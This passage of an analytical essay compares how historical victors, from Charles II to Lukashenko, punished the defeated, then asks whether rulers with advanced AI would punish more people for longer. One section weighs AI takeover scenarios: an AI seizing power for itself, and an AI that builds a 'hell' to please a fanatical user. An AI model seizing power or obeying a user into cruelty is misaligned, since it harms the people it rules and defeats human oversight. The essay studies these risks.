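The table compares the six cases, with China and North Korea in separate rows because only China stopped. The last column shows which of the three signs of a retributive motive appeared: harmless targets, high cost or secrecy.

| Case | Limits on the victor | Scope | Severity | Duration | What reduced or ended it | Signs of retribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
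| England, from 1660 | The king's promise, a Parliament of former opponents, unpaid soldiers | 104 named people | 14 executions, prison, hanged corpses | Two years of executions, life for most prisoners | A pardon with a closed list | Harmless targets |
| Stalin's rivals, from 1928 | Foreign borders, few limits at home | Rival leaders and their circles, over 18,000 wives | Execution, five to eight years in camps | 25 years | Stalin's death | All three, in the case of Trotsky's younger son |
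| Spain, from 1939 | Too few judges and cells | Some 280,000 prisoners in 1940 | About 50,000 executions | A few years for most prisoners, three decades for the law | Full prisons, then parole | Harmless targets |
| Western Germany, from 1945 | Law, voters at home, need for German help | About 950,000 people judged in the American zone | Several hundred executions, mostly fines | Until 1958 (Hess until 1987) | Overloaded tribunals, need for German soldiers | Harmless target and high cost, for Hess only |
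| China, from 1949 | Few | Perhaps 30 million people with bad labels | Some executions, then lost votes, careers and marriages | 30 years, with traces until 1987 | New leaders after Mao | Harmless targets, lost talent |
| North Korea, from 1957 | Few, apart from bribery | 20 to 27 per cent of the population | From lost careers to camps for whole families | Nearly 70 years so far | Nothing yet, though money has weakened it | Harmless targets, partial secrecy |
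| Belarus, since 2020 | Dependence on Russia, sanctions, few judges and cells | At least 10,058 prosecutions | Home confinement or prison, up to 25 years | Six years so far | Sanctions relief, in part | Growing secrecy |

### Whether fewer limits mean harsher punishment

The cases loosely support this claim. Charles II and the western Allies had to consider other people's wishes more than most of these victors did, and they executed few of their enemies. After their wars, Spain executed about one inhabitant in 500 and England about one in 360,000.

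Different limits reduced different punishments. In Spain, a shortage of cells cut the number of prisoners but had no effect on bans from teaching or from living in one's home town. Punishments that required few resources from the victor, such as class labels, North Korea's songbun and listing as an extremist in Belarus, also tended to last longest.

Limits on a victor are also easy to find once he has been lenient. Franco needed farmers and teachers too, but he jailed or dismissed so many of them that nobody counts this need as a limit on him. Another reason six famous cases cannot settle the question is that historians have little to write about when a victor lets everybody go home, so such cases are less likely to become famous.

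Wider data on civil wars reduce both problems, because researchers can record who won before they look at what the winner did. Complete defeats are common. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* reports that only 20 per cent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, and most of the others ended with the losers' "extermination, expulsion, or capitulation". Massacres are less common. About a third of the civil wars between 1960 and 2000 (50 of 152) involved mass killings of civilians, and many of those killings took place during the fighting. Still, Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, counts nearly 50 genocides and political mass murders from the Second World War to the early 2000s, with at least 12 million victims.

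Licklider's *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993* (1995) examined 91 civil wars. In wars over identity, such as ethnicity or religion, military victories were less likely than settlements to break down into new fighting, but more likely to be followed by genocide. Uzonyi's *Civil War Victory and the Onset of Genocide and Politicide* (2015) tested a similar idea on all the periods after civil wars between 1955 and 2009. Governments were more likely to begin mass killing after a clear victory than after a settlement or an inconclusive end. Uzonyi argues that this is because a victor can hunt dissidents across the country without fearing armed resistance. He also argues that victors are more likely to kill political opponents than to destroy an ethnic group, because their political enemies are spread across many groups.

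Victors may act as they do because bloodier wars left them angrier, but the evidence that wars ending in victory are bloodier is mixed. Mason (2007), in *Sustaining the Peace After Civil War*, cites an average of 170,706 battle deaths in wars that ended in victory and 87,487 in those that ended in a settlement. Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars*, used a different list of wars and found no statistically significant gap in battle deaths. In her data, wars that ended in a settlement killed a larger share of the population.

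Toft's main finding is that it matters who wins. War resumed after 8 of 48 government victories and only 2 of 33 rebel victories. Toft also tracked countries on a 21-point scale from extreme autocracy to full democracy. They became one or two points more autocratic in the decades after a government victory, and more than two points less autocratic within twenty years of a rebel victory. The scale measures political institutions, so it is a poor guide to how many losers went to prison.

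Toft suggests that rebels start without an army or a treasury and have to win public support to survive. Yoweri Museveni's rebels, who took power in Uganda in 1986, gave senior posts to leaders of other parties and absorbed soldiers from the armies they had defeated. That generosity had limits, as Kizza Besigye's later trial for treason shows.

Fear of losing can also restrain the people who carry out the punishment, until their side has won. Keels and Greig (2023) argue in *Fair-Weather Abusers?* that government soldiers become less willing to attack civilians when rebels are gaining ground, because the soldiers may have to answer for it after the war.

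### The Confederates after 1865

The Union won the American Civil War as completely as Franco won in Spain. The war had killed more than 600,000 people, yet the victors executed nobody for treason afterwards. At Appomattox in April 1865, General Ulysses Grant let Robert E. Lee's soldiers go home and promised the federal authorities would leave them alone if they obeyed the law. When a grand jury indicted Lee for treason that June, Grant insisted that the promise protected Lee, and the case went no further.

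Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, spent two years in a fortress but never stood trial. The Constitution required a trial in the state where he had committed the crime, and prosecutors feared that a Virginia jury would acquit him and so appear to approve of secession. President Andrew Johnson had said that traitors should be punished and impoverished, but he began issuing pardons in May 1865 and by the end of 1868 had pardoned everyone who remained. The army did hang Henry Wirz, commander of the prison camp at Andersonville, where about 13,000 Union prisoners died.

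Slave owners lost the roughly four million people they had enslaved, without compensation. But emancipation had become an aim of the war, so it is poor evidence that the victors wanted to punish. An 1868 constitutional amendment barred many former officials who had joined the rebellion from holding office, and Congress lifted the ban for nearly all of them in 1872.

Black southerners suffered much of the harm this leniency caused, although about 180,000 Black soldiers had fought for the Union. Early in 1865 the army set aside land along the southern coast for freed families, and some 40,000 people settled there. Johnson gave most of the land back to the planters he had pardoned. Former Confederates returned to the southern legislatures, which passed laws allowing officials to arrest Black people who had no job and hire out their labour. In 1866 white mobs killed dozens of Black people in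 Memphis and dozens more in New Orleans.

Congress responded by putting most of the South under military rule and giving Black men there the vote. But in 1877 federal troops stopped protecting the South's last Republican governments. Southern states later took the vote away from most Black citizens, who did not securely regain it until 1965.

Hanging Lee and Davis would probably not have prevented this. The freed families needed land and soldiers to protect them. Keeping the planters' estates and barring their leaders from office for longer would have been instrumental punishments, but the government gave these up along with revenge. A lenient victor can therefore leave a defeated enemy free to harm the people who helped defeat it.

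Nigeria's government also completely defeated the breakaway state of Biafra, which surrendered in January 1970. President Yakubu Gowon then declared that there was "no victor, no vanquished". Tufts University's *Nigeria* quotes an assessment that this is the best example of a civil war ending without open recrimination, although the Igbo, Biafra's main ethnic group, remained marginalised and repressed. Both wars show that complete victory need not lead to mass punishment, even after enormous losses.

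### Whether zeal fades unless institutions or files preserve it

Victors usually did most of their killing early, as the Nationalists did in Catalonia and Charles II's government did in England. Punishments that required officials to act each time, such as arrests and executions, faded faster than life sentences and class labels. Those lasted until somebody ended them, which could take decades.

The marriages that followed the end of China's political labels suggest that files preserve the ability to punish more than the wish to punish. The effect of files alone is not yet clear in Belarus, because it still has both the files and Lukashenko, who was angry in 2020.

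Stalin's zeal lasted for decades without any file to sustain it, and evidence from other countries suggests that he was not unusual. *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) covers 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. It defines a revolutionary leader as someone who personally helped to overthrow a country's main institutions and transform its society. Such leaders held power in 13 per cent of the years studied, but 18 of the 41 mass killings began under them. After allowing for war, political instability and other causes, Kim estimates that the chance of a mass killing beginning in a given year is 1.3 per cent under a revolutionary leader and 0.3 per cent under other leaders.

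The danger was highest just after the revolution, then fell, but began to rise again after these leaders had been in office for about six years. The higher risk was clear only among leaders whose ideology excluded some groups from society. Kim attributes it to the leaders' beliefs, their tolerance of risk, their past success with violence and the loyal organisations they had built while fighting.

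These results rest on few cases, and some of the later victims were not the old enemy. A leader who seizes farms ten years after a revolution, for example, makes new opponents. Still, the study suggests that time alone does not make such a ruler safe. A change of ruler did more to reduce the danger in the Soviet Union and China, but not in North Korea, where the founder's family kept power.

### Whether punishment shrinks when the victor needs the losers

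England, western Germany and Belarus fit this claim best, although Lukashenko needed something from the United States rather than from his prisoners. China fits partly, since its new leaders wanted economic growth. Spain and the Soviet Union fit less well, since Franco needed prison space more than he needed the prisoners, and Stalin's successors had no pressing use for the women they released.

Victors' needs can also keep people in prison, as they did with Spain's convict labourers and with Hess. It is more accurate to say that victors reduce a punishment when continuing it would deprive them of something they want, such as money, the losers' help or a deal with somebody else.

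Data on fallen rulers are consistent with this. About 8 per cent of leaders who lost office through regular means, such as losing an election, later suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 per cent of those who lost it through irregular means, such as a coup. *Accountable for what?* reports that 47 per cent of dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2004 suffered one of these fates. Democratic Audit (2016) gives much lower figures for all rulers outside the West who had left power since 1989, with 6.5 per cent going to jail and 2 per cent meeting a violent death. These figures leave out exile and include rulers who stepped down after elections.

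Exile may not be a punishment, because most exiled leaders eventually go home. Exile has also become rarer. Escriba-Folch and Krcmaric, in *Where do ousted dictators go?*, found that by 2012 fewer than 10 per cent of ousted dictators went into exile.

Rulers who keep some power after they fall are punished less. Escribà-Folch found, in data for 1946 to 2000, that strategic reasons often kept new democracies from punishing former dictators. Dictators who had ruled through personal power were more likely to be punished than those who had ruled through an army or a party. An army or a party can outlast its leader and make trouble for the new government, whereas a personal following may disappear with him. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Dealing with Dictators*, found that dictators who imposed a constitution that stayed in force after democracy arrived were less likely to be punished severely.

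### Why the data cannot separate retribution from security

Uzonyi's finding fits both motives, because a victor with no armed enemy left can safely take revenge or kill people who might rebel later. The punishment of fallen dictators is no easier to interpret, since they are usually both the people the new rulers blame most and those most able to return to power.

One way to judge the motive is to ask whether killing after a victory makes the victor safer. Uzonyi and Hanania, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018), studied all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. Peace lasted longer if the government had carried out mass killings during the war, but fighting resumed sooner if the killings began afterward. Uzonyi and Hanania argue that killing after the war creates grievances without reducing the opponents' ability to fight. The University of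 Kansas' *Study* (2016) describes related work by Avdan and Uzonyi, who linked mass killings by governments to more domestic terrorism between 1971 and 2011.

On average, killing after a victory seems to put the victor in more danger, which resembles the second sign of retribution. But the victors may have wanted security and misjudged how to get it. Victors who expected another war also had more reason to kill. Uzonyi and Hanania tried to allow for such differences, but nobody can measure what each government feared.

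In the year after the Second World War, victors in Italy summarily executed about 10,000 people. *Why do the victors kill the vanquished?* compares two Italian provinces and concludes that earlier explanations cannot fully account for where the killings happened. It argues that former resistance fighters were trying to influence the country's political future, and that the legacy of the war also shaped what they did. Revenge could also have been a motive, since a fighter could choose victims whom he considered guilty and whose removal was politically useful.

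A better comparison would use records of individual losers and measure separately how dangerous each person still was and how much the victor blamed them. If victors punish for security, a skilled organiser who took no part in killing should suffer more than a dying man who once shot prisoners, and the reverse should hold if they punish for retribution. Parole files from Spain or Landsberg could support this test if researchers matched prisoners by age, health and political following and compared how long the victor held them.

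Deterrence would remain a possible motive, because punishing a dying man can frighten others. Researchers would also have to compare punishments the public heard about with punishments the victor expected to keep secret. To learn whether retribution grows when punishing becomes easier, they would need a case where the ease of punishing changed for reasons unrelated to the danger enemies posed, as when California made counties pay more for young offenders. Similarly, an army might capture a large, empty prison. If it then locked up more harmless people whom it blamed, but no additional dangerous ones, the extra punishment would probably be retribution.

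Even this test depends on knowing what the victor believed. If a victor punishes harmless people because he wrongly fears them, as Stalin may have done, the punishment will look like revenge in the records.

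## Whether victors with advanced AI would punish more people for longer

Every victor described so far had to pay for punishment, lacked information about some of his enemies or depended on other people. Some writers argue that a ruler equipped with advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the work people do, would escape these limits. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some of the people who might win such power want their enemies to suffer more than any practical purpose requires.
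2. Expense, poor information and dependence on others now keep such people from doing all they want.
3. Advanced AI would make it cheap to find enemies, guard them and keep them alive, and would do work that human subordinates might refuse.
4. The wish to punish does not fade.

David Althaus and his co-authors give the fullest version of this argument in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026). They define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, hate a group they consider evil, and are willing to use any violence. Most people, they say, want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and do not want extreme or permanent suffering. Fanatics may want to punish far more people, and more severely, because they think more people are guilty and that the guilty cannot reform. With advanced AI, fanatics could punish everyone they consider guilty,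 "potentially forever, at relatively small cost".

### Whether the victor would be human

In January 2025, Tom Davidson compared a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself, in an article that also appeared as Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He expects AI systems to behave better than people on average, because developers can monitor them and reward kindness, whereas evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness.

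But neither kind of victor would be average. If an AI seized power, its developers would have failed to make it obedient, and they might also have failed to give it good values. An AI with strange goals might waste the future, but it would not want revenge. A person who took over the world would probably be more self-obsessed and callous than most. Davidson leans towards thinking the human would be worse, partly because people are more likely to do evil out of sadism or revenge.

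*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) gives a similar reason for expecting little revenge from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Punishment achieves nothing by itself, so wanting it is probably a human way of thinking. This is a guess, since nobody has studied such minds. Davidson acknowledges that AI systems learn from human writing, including its malice, and that future training may reward completing tasks more than being kind. Althaus and colleagues imagine an AI so eager to please a religious fanatic that it builds a hell because its user expects one to exist. Wider and longer punishment is most plausible under a human ruler with an obedient AI, because the ruler would already want revenge.

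### How many people want endless punishment

Althaus and his co-authors tested the first premise by surveying 3,082 adults in six countries. Three questions, labelled "create hell", "want system" and "would create system", measured support for extreme, eternal punishment on a seven-point scale. The survey also asked how long such punishment should last and what proportion of all people "deserves unbearable pain forever". The researchers classed respondents as "consistent and concerning" if they scored 5 or more on one of the three questions, chose "Forever" for the duration, and said that at least 1 per cent of people deserved such pain.

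| Question | United States, Britain, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures come from only 1,084 of the 3,082 people. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check, did not claim to have answered with complete honesty, or gave badly contradictory answers, such as that 80 per cent of humanity deserved a very happy life and 50 per cent deserved endless pain. A stricter sample of 748 gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

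The share of Pakistani respondents counted as supporting hell depends heavily on which answers are required. About 51 per cent agreed with creating hell, 25 per cent agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent gave both of those answers and thought that at least 1 per cent of people deserved it. Only 13 per cent of the original Pakistani sample met the conditions for inclusion, so even the 10.5 per cent figure is uncertain.

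Althaus and his co-authors warn that answers to abstract hypothetical questions are known to be unreliable. The respondents were paid to take the survey online, so some may have hurried to earn more per hour. Some may have used the questions to express their dislike of evil people, and others may have supported hell as a deterrent rather than for its own sake. But the researchers also point out that a powerful AI might let a ruler carry out a wish by stating it, so that acting on a cruel opinion would take no more effort than giving it in a survey.

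More than half of the 1,084 respondents said that at least 1 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, deserved unbearable pain for ever, and a quarter said 7 per cent or more. Even if most of them would never act on their answers, the survey makes it hard to claim that only a handful of people could want this.

The survey is weaker evidence about rulers, who are not a random sample of the population. Support for creating hell was somewhat higher among people who scored higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) or agreed with fanatical statements (0.26 to 0.37). Althaus and his co-authors write that most fanatical rulers took power through coups or revolutions, which attract people with few scruples about violence. This fits Kim's finding that mass killings were more likely to begin under revolutionary leaders, but neither shows how many would-be rulers want endless punishment.

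### Whether cost is what holds victors back

In Anderson and Putterman's game, players kept a sense of proportion even when punishment was free, and richer players did not punish more. So the wealth AI might create is not by itself a reason to expect harsher victors. But the argument about AI depends only on a minority wanting to punish without limit, and the game could not detect such people.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache's 2013 article *Enhanced punishment* discussed how technology could make punishment harsher. She wrote it after a British court gave life sentences to a mother and stepfather who had starved and beaten a four-year-old boy to death. David Wallace objected in a comment that whips, racks and starvation diets are cheap and have been available for centuries, and that Britain avoids them because it thinks they are wrong. On this view, cheaper punishment would not sway a government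 with moral objections, and a ruler without scruples does not need new technology to be cruel.

Wallace's point applies better to how severely victors punish than to how many people they punish or for how long. A torturer needs only simple tools, but holding 100,000 people for forty years takes guards, food and buildings. Cost limited punishment in Franco's Spain and during denazification, but not at Landsberg, where there were few prisoners.

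### What AI would make cheaper

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including number-plate readers and vans with facial recognition cameras. It reports that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance. It also found that governments were turning administrative records into tools for policing and political punishment, and that officials sometimes ignored the rules meant to keep humans in charge. The study relied on public information about secretive systems and did not measure whether they led to more people being punished. In Belarus the police can already find more people than the courts and prisons can handle, so better searching would greatly widen punishment only if judging and holding people also became easier.

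Machines could replace guards as well as detectives. Roache argued that prison staff have an interest in keeping prisoners fairly content so they can manage them safely, and that robot officers would remove this limit. Wallace replied that human staff have run very cruel prisons, past and present. The historical cases partly support Wallace. On the Syrian coast, the fighters were more vengeful than the government wanted, but Sulla had to bribe and threaten Romans to hunt his enemies. An obedient machine force would remove the check that reluctant subordinates provide, but it would also let a ruler enforce a promised amnesty.

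The four premises leave out what may be the largest change, which is that a victor whose machines could fight, farm and run the offices would need nothing from the losers. The United States released war criminals from Landsberg prison because it needed German soldiers, and the wish for economic growth helped end class labels in China. A victor with advanced AI might have no such reason to forgive. He would also have no use for forced labour, so he might release some prisoners whom Franco would have kept at work.

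Advanced AI would also make mercy easier. Davidson notes that people often behave badly to gain or protect something, and that a ruler with complete security and great wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI* makes a similar point about a superintelligence, which could probably keep people happy using a negligible share of its resources. Constant surveillance would also make it safer to release former enemies, as complete records already could in Belarus. AI should therefore reduce punishment that serves security or profit, and increase punishment that a victor wants for its own sake. The total amount of punishment might fall if the victor's motives were mostly practical.

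### The case that even Putin would not be cruel

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026) extends the argument about secure rulers to a hard case, the Russian president. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is what a person would want if they knew every relevant fact, became wiser and had as long as they liked to think. Habryka therefore imagines Putin with everything he wants and no rival to fear.

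Habryka thinks autocrats commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, by buying off allies and crushing rivals, and would not choose those acts for their own sake. He argues that the struggle for power selects mainly for competence, and that people tend to exaggerate how wicked enemy leaders are. He adds that Putin has friends and probably people he loves, and would want a world in which people like them flourished.

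Habryka accepts that a ruler might torture a hated enemy forever, and perhaps thousands of enemies. But he thinks this would outweigh the good in a vast future only if the ruler created new people to torture, such as trillions of copies of one enemy, and that very few people would want to do this. He is comparing a future under Putin with one that is empty or controlled by a non-human mind. A future could be far better than either of those and still include the endless torture of thousands of defeated enemies.

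Several readers thought Habryka too optimistic even about the larger question. Thane Ruthenis replied that some people enjoy terrorising others, and that cruelty to a despised group may be part of what they want rather than a means to power. A religious zealot who lost his faith might still think a just world needs a hell. Habryka answered that few such wishes would survive full knowledge. He put the chance that Putin enjoys cruelty for its own sake at about 3 per cent.

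Kaj Sotala argued that obsessive hatred does not respond to reasoning, since no amount of the enemy's pain feels like enough. The hater may refuse to reconsider because letting go would make the enemy suffer less. Sotala also pointed out that Stalin and the Kims became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared. That weakens the idea that security makes rulers kinder, though none of them was as secure as Habryka's hypothetical Putin, and Stalin still feared war and conspiracy.

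Zach Stein-Perlman worried more that Putin would never reflect. People dislike changing their minds and may ignore a human or AI adviser who implies that they have done wrong. Habryka thought that anyone with centuries to live would eventually want to become wiser, but a ruler can gain knowledge without questioning his values. Althaus and his co-authors make the same point about fanatics, who may think that becoming better means becoming more devout.

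Reflection would also come too late for many of the losers, because victors have usually done most of their killing early, before they felt secure or had time to think. A ruler who became wiser after twenty years could still free the surviving prisoners. If Habryka is right, security and reflection would therefore shorten punishment more than prevent it.

### Longer sentences and longer reigns

Roache's 2013 article listed three ways of making a sentence longer or making it feel longer:

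- Drugs or treatments that extend life could turn a life sentence into several hundred years.
- If a computer could run a copy of a person's mind a million times faster than a brain, the prisoner could live through 1,000 years in under nine hours.
- Drugs, or the design of the prison itself, could make time seem to pass more slowly.

Roache later explained in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of these and was studying, with Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen, the ethical questions they raise. Interrogators already distort people's sense of time, for example with constant light, but Roache said in an interview excerpted by Gizmodo that she knew of no prison that slowed prisoners' sense of time as a punishment.

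The last two ideas are relevant to victors because of cost. The Next Web (2018) put the cost of keeping a British prisoner at more than £30,000 a year, so 1,000 ordinary years would cost over £30 million. A drug that produced the same experience in one night would cost only the price of a pill and a night's detention. Such a drug would let the state increase a prisoner's suffering without spending more.

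A longer life in prison may not always be a harsher punishment. Roache observed that many Americans on death row ask for life imprisonment instead, preferring more years in prison to fewer. Sandberg expects prisoners to adapt better than outsiders imagine. Luke Davies disagreed in Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, arguing that a sentence of many lifetimes could make life not worth living, and that a drug which left a prisoner alone with his thoughts for what felt like years would be torture. Even if prisoners do adapt to long sentences, a victor who wanted them to suffer could keep changing the conditions.

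Roache doubts that philosophers will ever settle whether a mind copied into a computer, or "uploaded", would be the same person. That should trouble a victor who wants the guilty person to suffer, because he might be punishing a new mind that had done nothing. But in experiments on revenge, some people accept punishing an offender's teammate instead, which suggests that not every victor would care.

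Sandberg raised the possibility that punishments would become much longer without anyone deciding to lengthen them. If life extension became common and people came to see it as a right, prisoners would receive it too. A sentence of several hundred years, which today means dying in prison, would then last for centuries.

Rulers might also live longer. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that life extension, or a digital copy of a ruler's mind, could let a dictator govern indefinitely. The surviving wives of Stalin's victims were freed after he died, and class labels in China ended only after Mao died. Such punishments have ended most reliably when the ruler died, so they might never end under a ruler who didn't die, although a dynasty can have much the same effect, as in North Korea.

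The zeal to punish might still fade, as it did among the western Europeans who judged collaborators after 1945. But fading zeal alone did not free the prisoners at Landsberg, and a ruler with an automated prison would not have a yearly bill to remind him that he was still holding anyone. Followers could also keep the anger alive. Althaus and his co-authors describe "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to seem the most committed, until anyone who proposes a milder punishment looks like a traitor. They call the idea speculative, though they see something like it in China's Cultural Revolution.

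### An illustrative calculation

Multiplying scope, severity and duration gives a rough total for the punishment a victor inflicts. Suppose a victor in a country of ten million people imprisons 10,000 opponents for five years each. Belarus has had close to that many political prosecutions since 2020. If ordinary imprisonment has a severity of 1, the total is 50,000 prison-years. The other rows use assumed values, not forecasts, to show how each change affects the total.

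| What changes | People | Severity | Years | Total prison-years | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 50,000 | 1 |
| The victor punishes 1 per cent of the population | 100,000 | 1 | 5 | 500,000 | 10 times |
| Conditions become twice as bad | 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 100,000 | 2 times |
| Nobody leaves prison alive | 10,000 | 1 | 40 | 400,000 | 8 times |
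| Prisoners live for 1,000 years and nobody is freed | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 million | 200 times |
| More people, worse conditions and 1,000 years | 100,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 200 million | 4,000 times |

A fall in the price of punishment alone would have a much smaller effect. Players in Anderson and Putterman's game did nearly twice as much harm when punishment was free as when a dollar of harm cost 10 cents, and about six times as much as when it cost 60 cents. If victors responded in the same way, free punishment would raise the total from 50,000 prison-years to between 100,000 and 300,000. A lower price works by leading the victor to punish more people, treat them worse or hold them longer, so its effect should not be multiplied by the increases in those three things. A 4,000-fold increase requires a victor who wants far more punishment than these players did.

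The AI that police use now mainly affects how many people are punished, by finding them. More advanced technology could have its largest effect on how long punishment lasts. The number of people punished cannot exceed the population unless the victor makes copies of people, and there is probably a limit to how much pain a person can feel at once. Even without new medicine, punishments would last eight times as long if machines ran the prisons and nobody ordered a release. With life extension, there would be no obvious limit to how long they could last.

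Whether it rose that far would depend on how likely somebody was to end the punishment. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that the ruler, a successor or a rebellion frees everyone. The table gives the average time a prisoner would serve if prisoners died after 40 years and if they never died.

| Yearly chance of release | Prisoners die after 40 years | Prisoners do not die |
|---|---|---|
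| 5 per cent | 17 years | 20 years |
| 1 per cent | 33 years | 100 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 39 years | 1,000 years |

If a punishment has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, life extension adds less than three years to the average sentence, compared with about 960 years if the chance is 0.1 per cent. Longer lives therefore matter a great deal only if almost nothing else can end the punishment, so the larger totals depend mostly on the assumption that the wish to punish does not fade.

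A few unforgiving victors could also dominate the average. If nine victors out of ten freed their prisoners after five years and the tenth held them for 1,000, the average would be 104.5 years, although the typical victor would still free prisoners after five. The argument can therefore hold even if most victors are not cruel, but its conclusion is then about rare, extreme cases and not what victors with AI would usually do.

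### Choosing better rulers or spreading power

Althaus and his co-authors favour measures to stop people from using AI to stage coups, controls on the computing power needed to build advanced systems, and AI systems that are not fanatical. They also want rules for governing advanced AI that fanatics could not capture. They describe most of these recommendations as tentative.

One reader of the essay objected that the danger lies in the imbalance of power, because even a benevolent ruler's values may change. The reader preferred to spread power widely enough that people can fight back. A reply defending the essay argued that the values of whoever holds power matter more, and cited the relatively peaceful years of American dominance after 1990.

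The historical cases give each side some support. The Union in 1865 and Nigeria's government in 1970 won completely and did not carry out mass punishment, so an imbalance of power does not by itself make victors vengeful. But victors who did want to punish mostly stopped because they ran out of prison space, needed something from others, or died. Keeping fanatics out of power would make such punishment less likely to begin. Spreading power would raise the yearly chance of release, and the calculation suggests that this chance determines whether a sentence lasts twenty years or a thousand.
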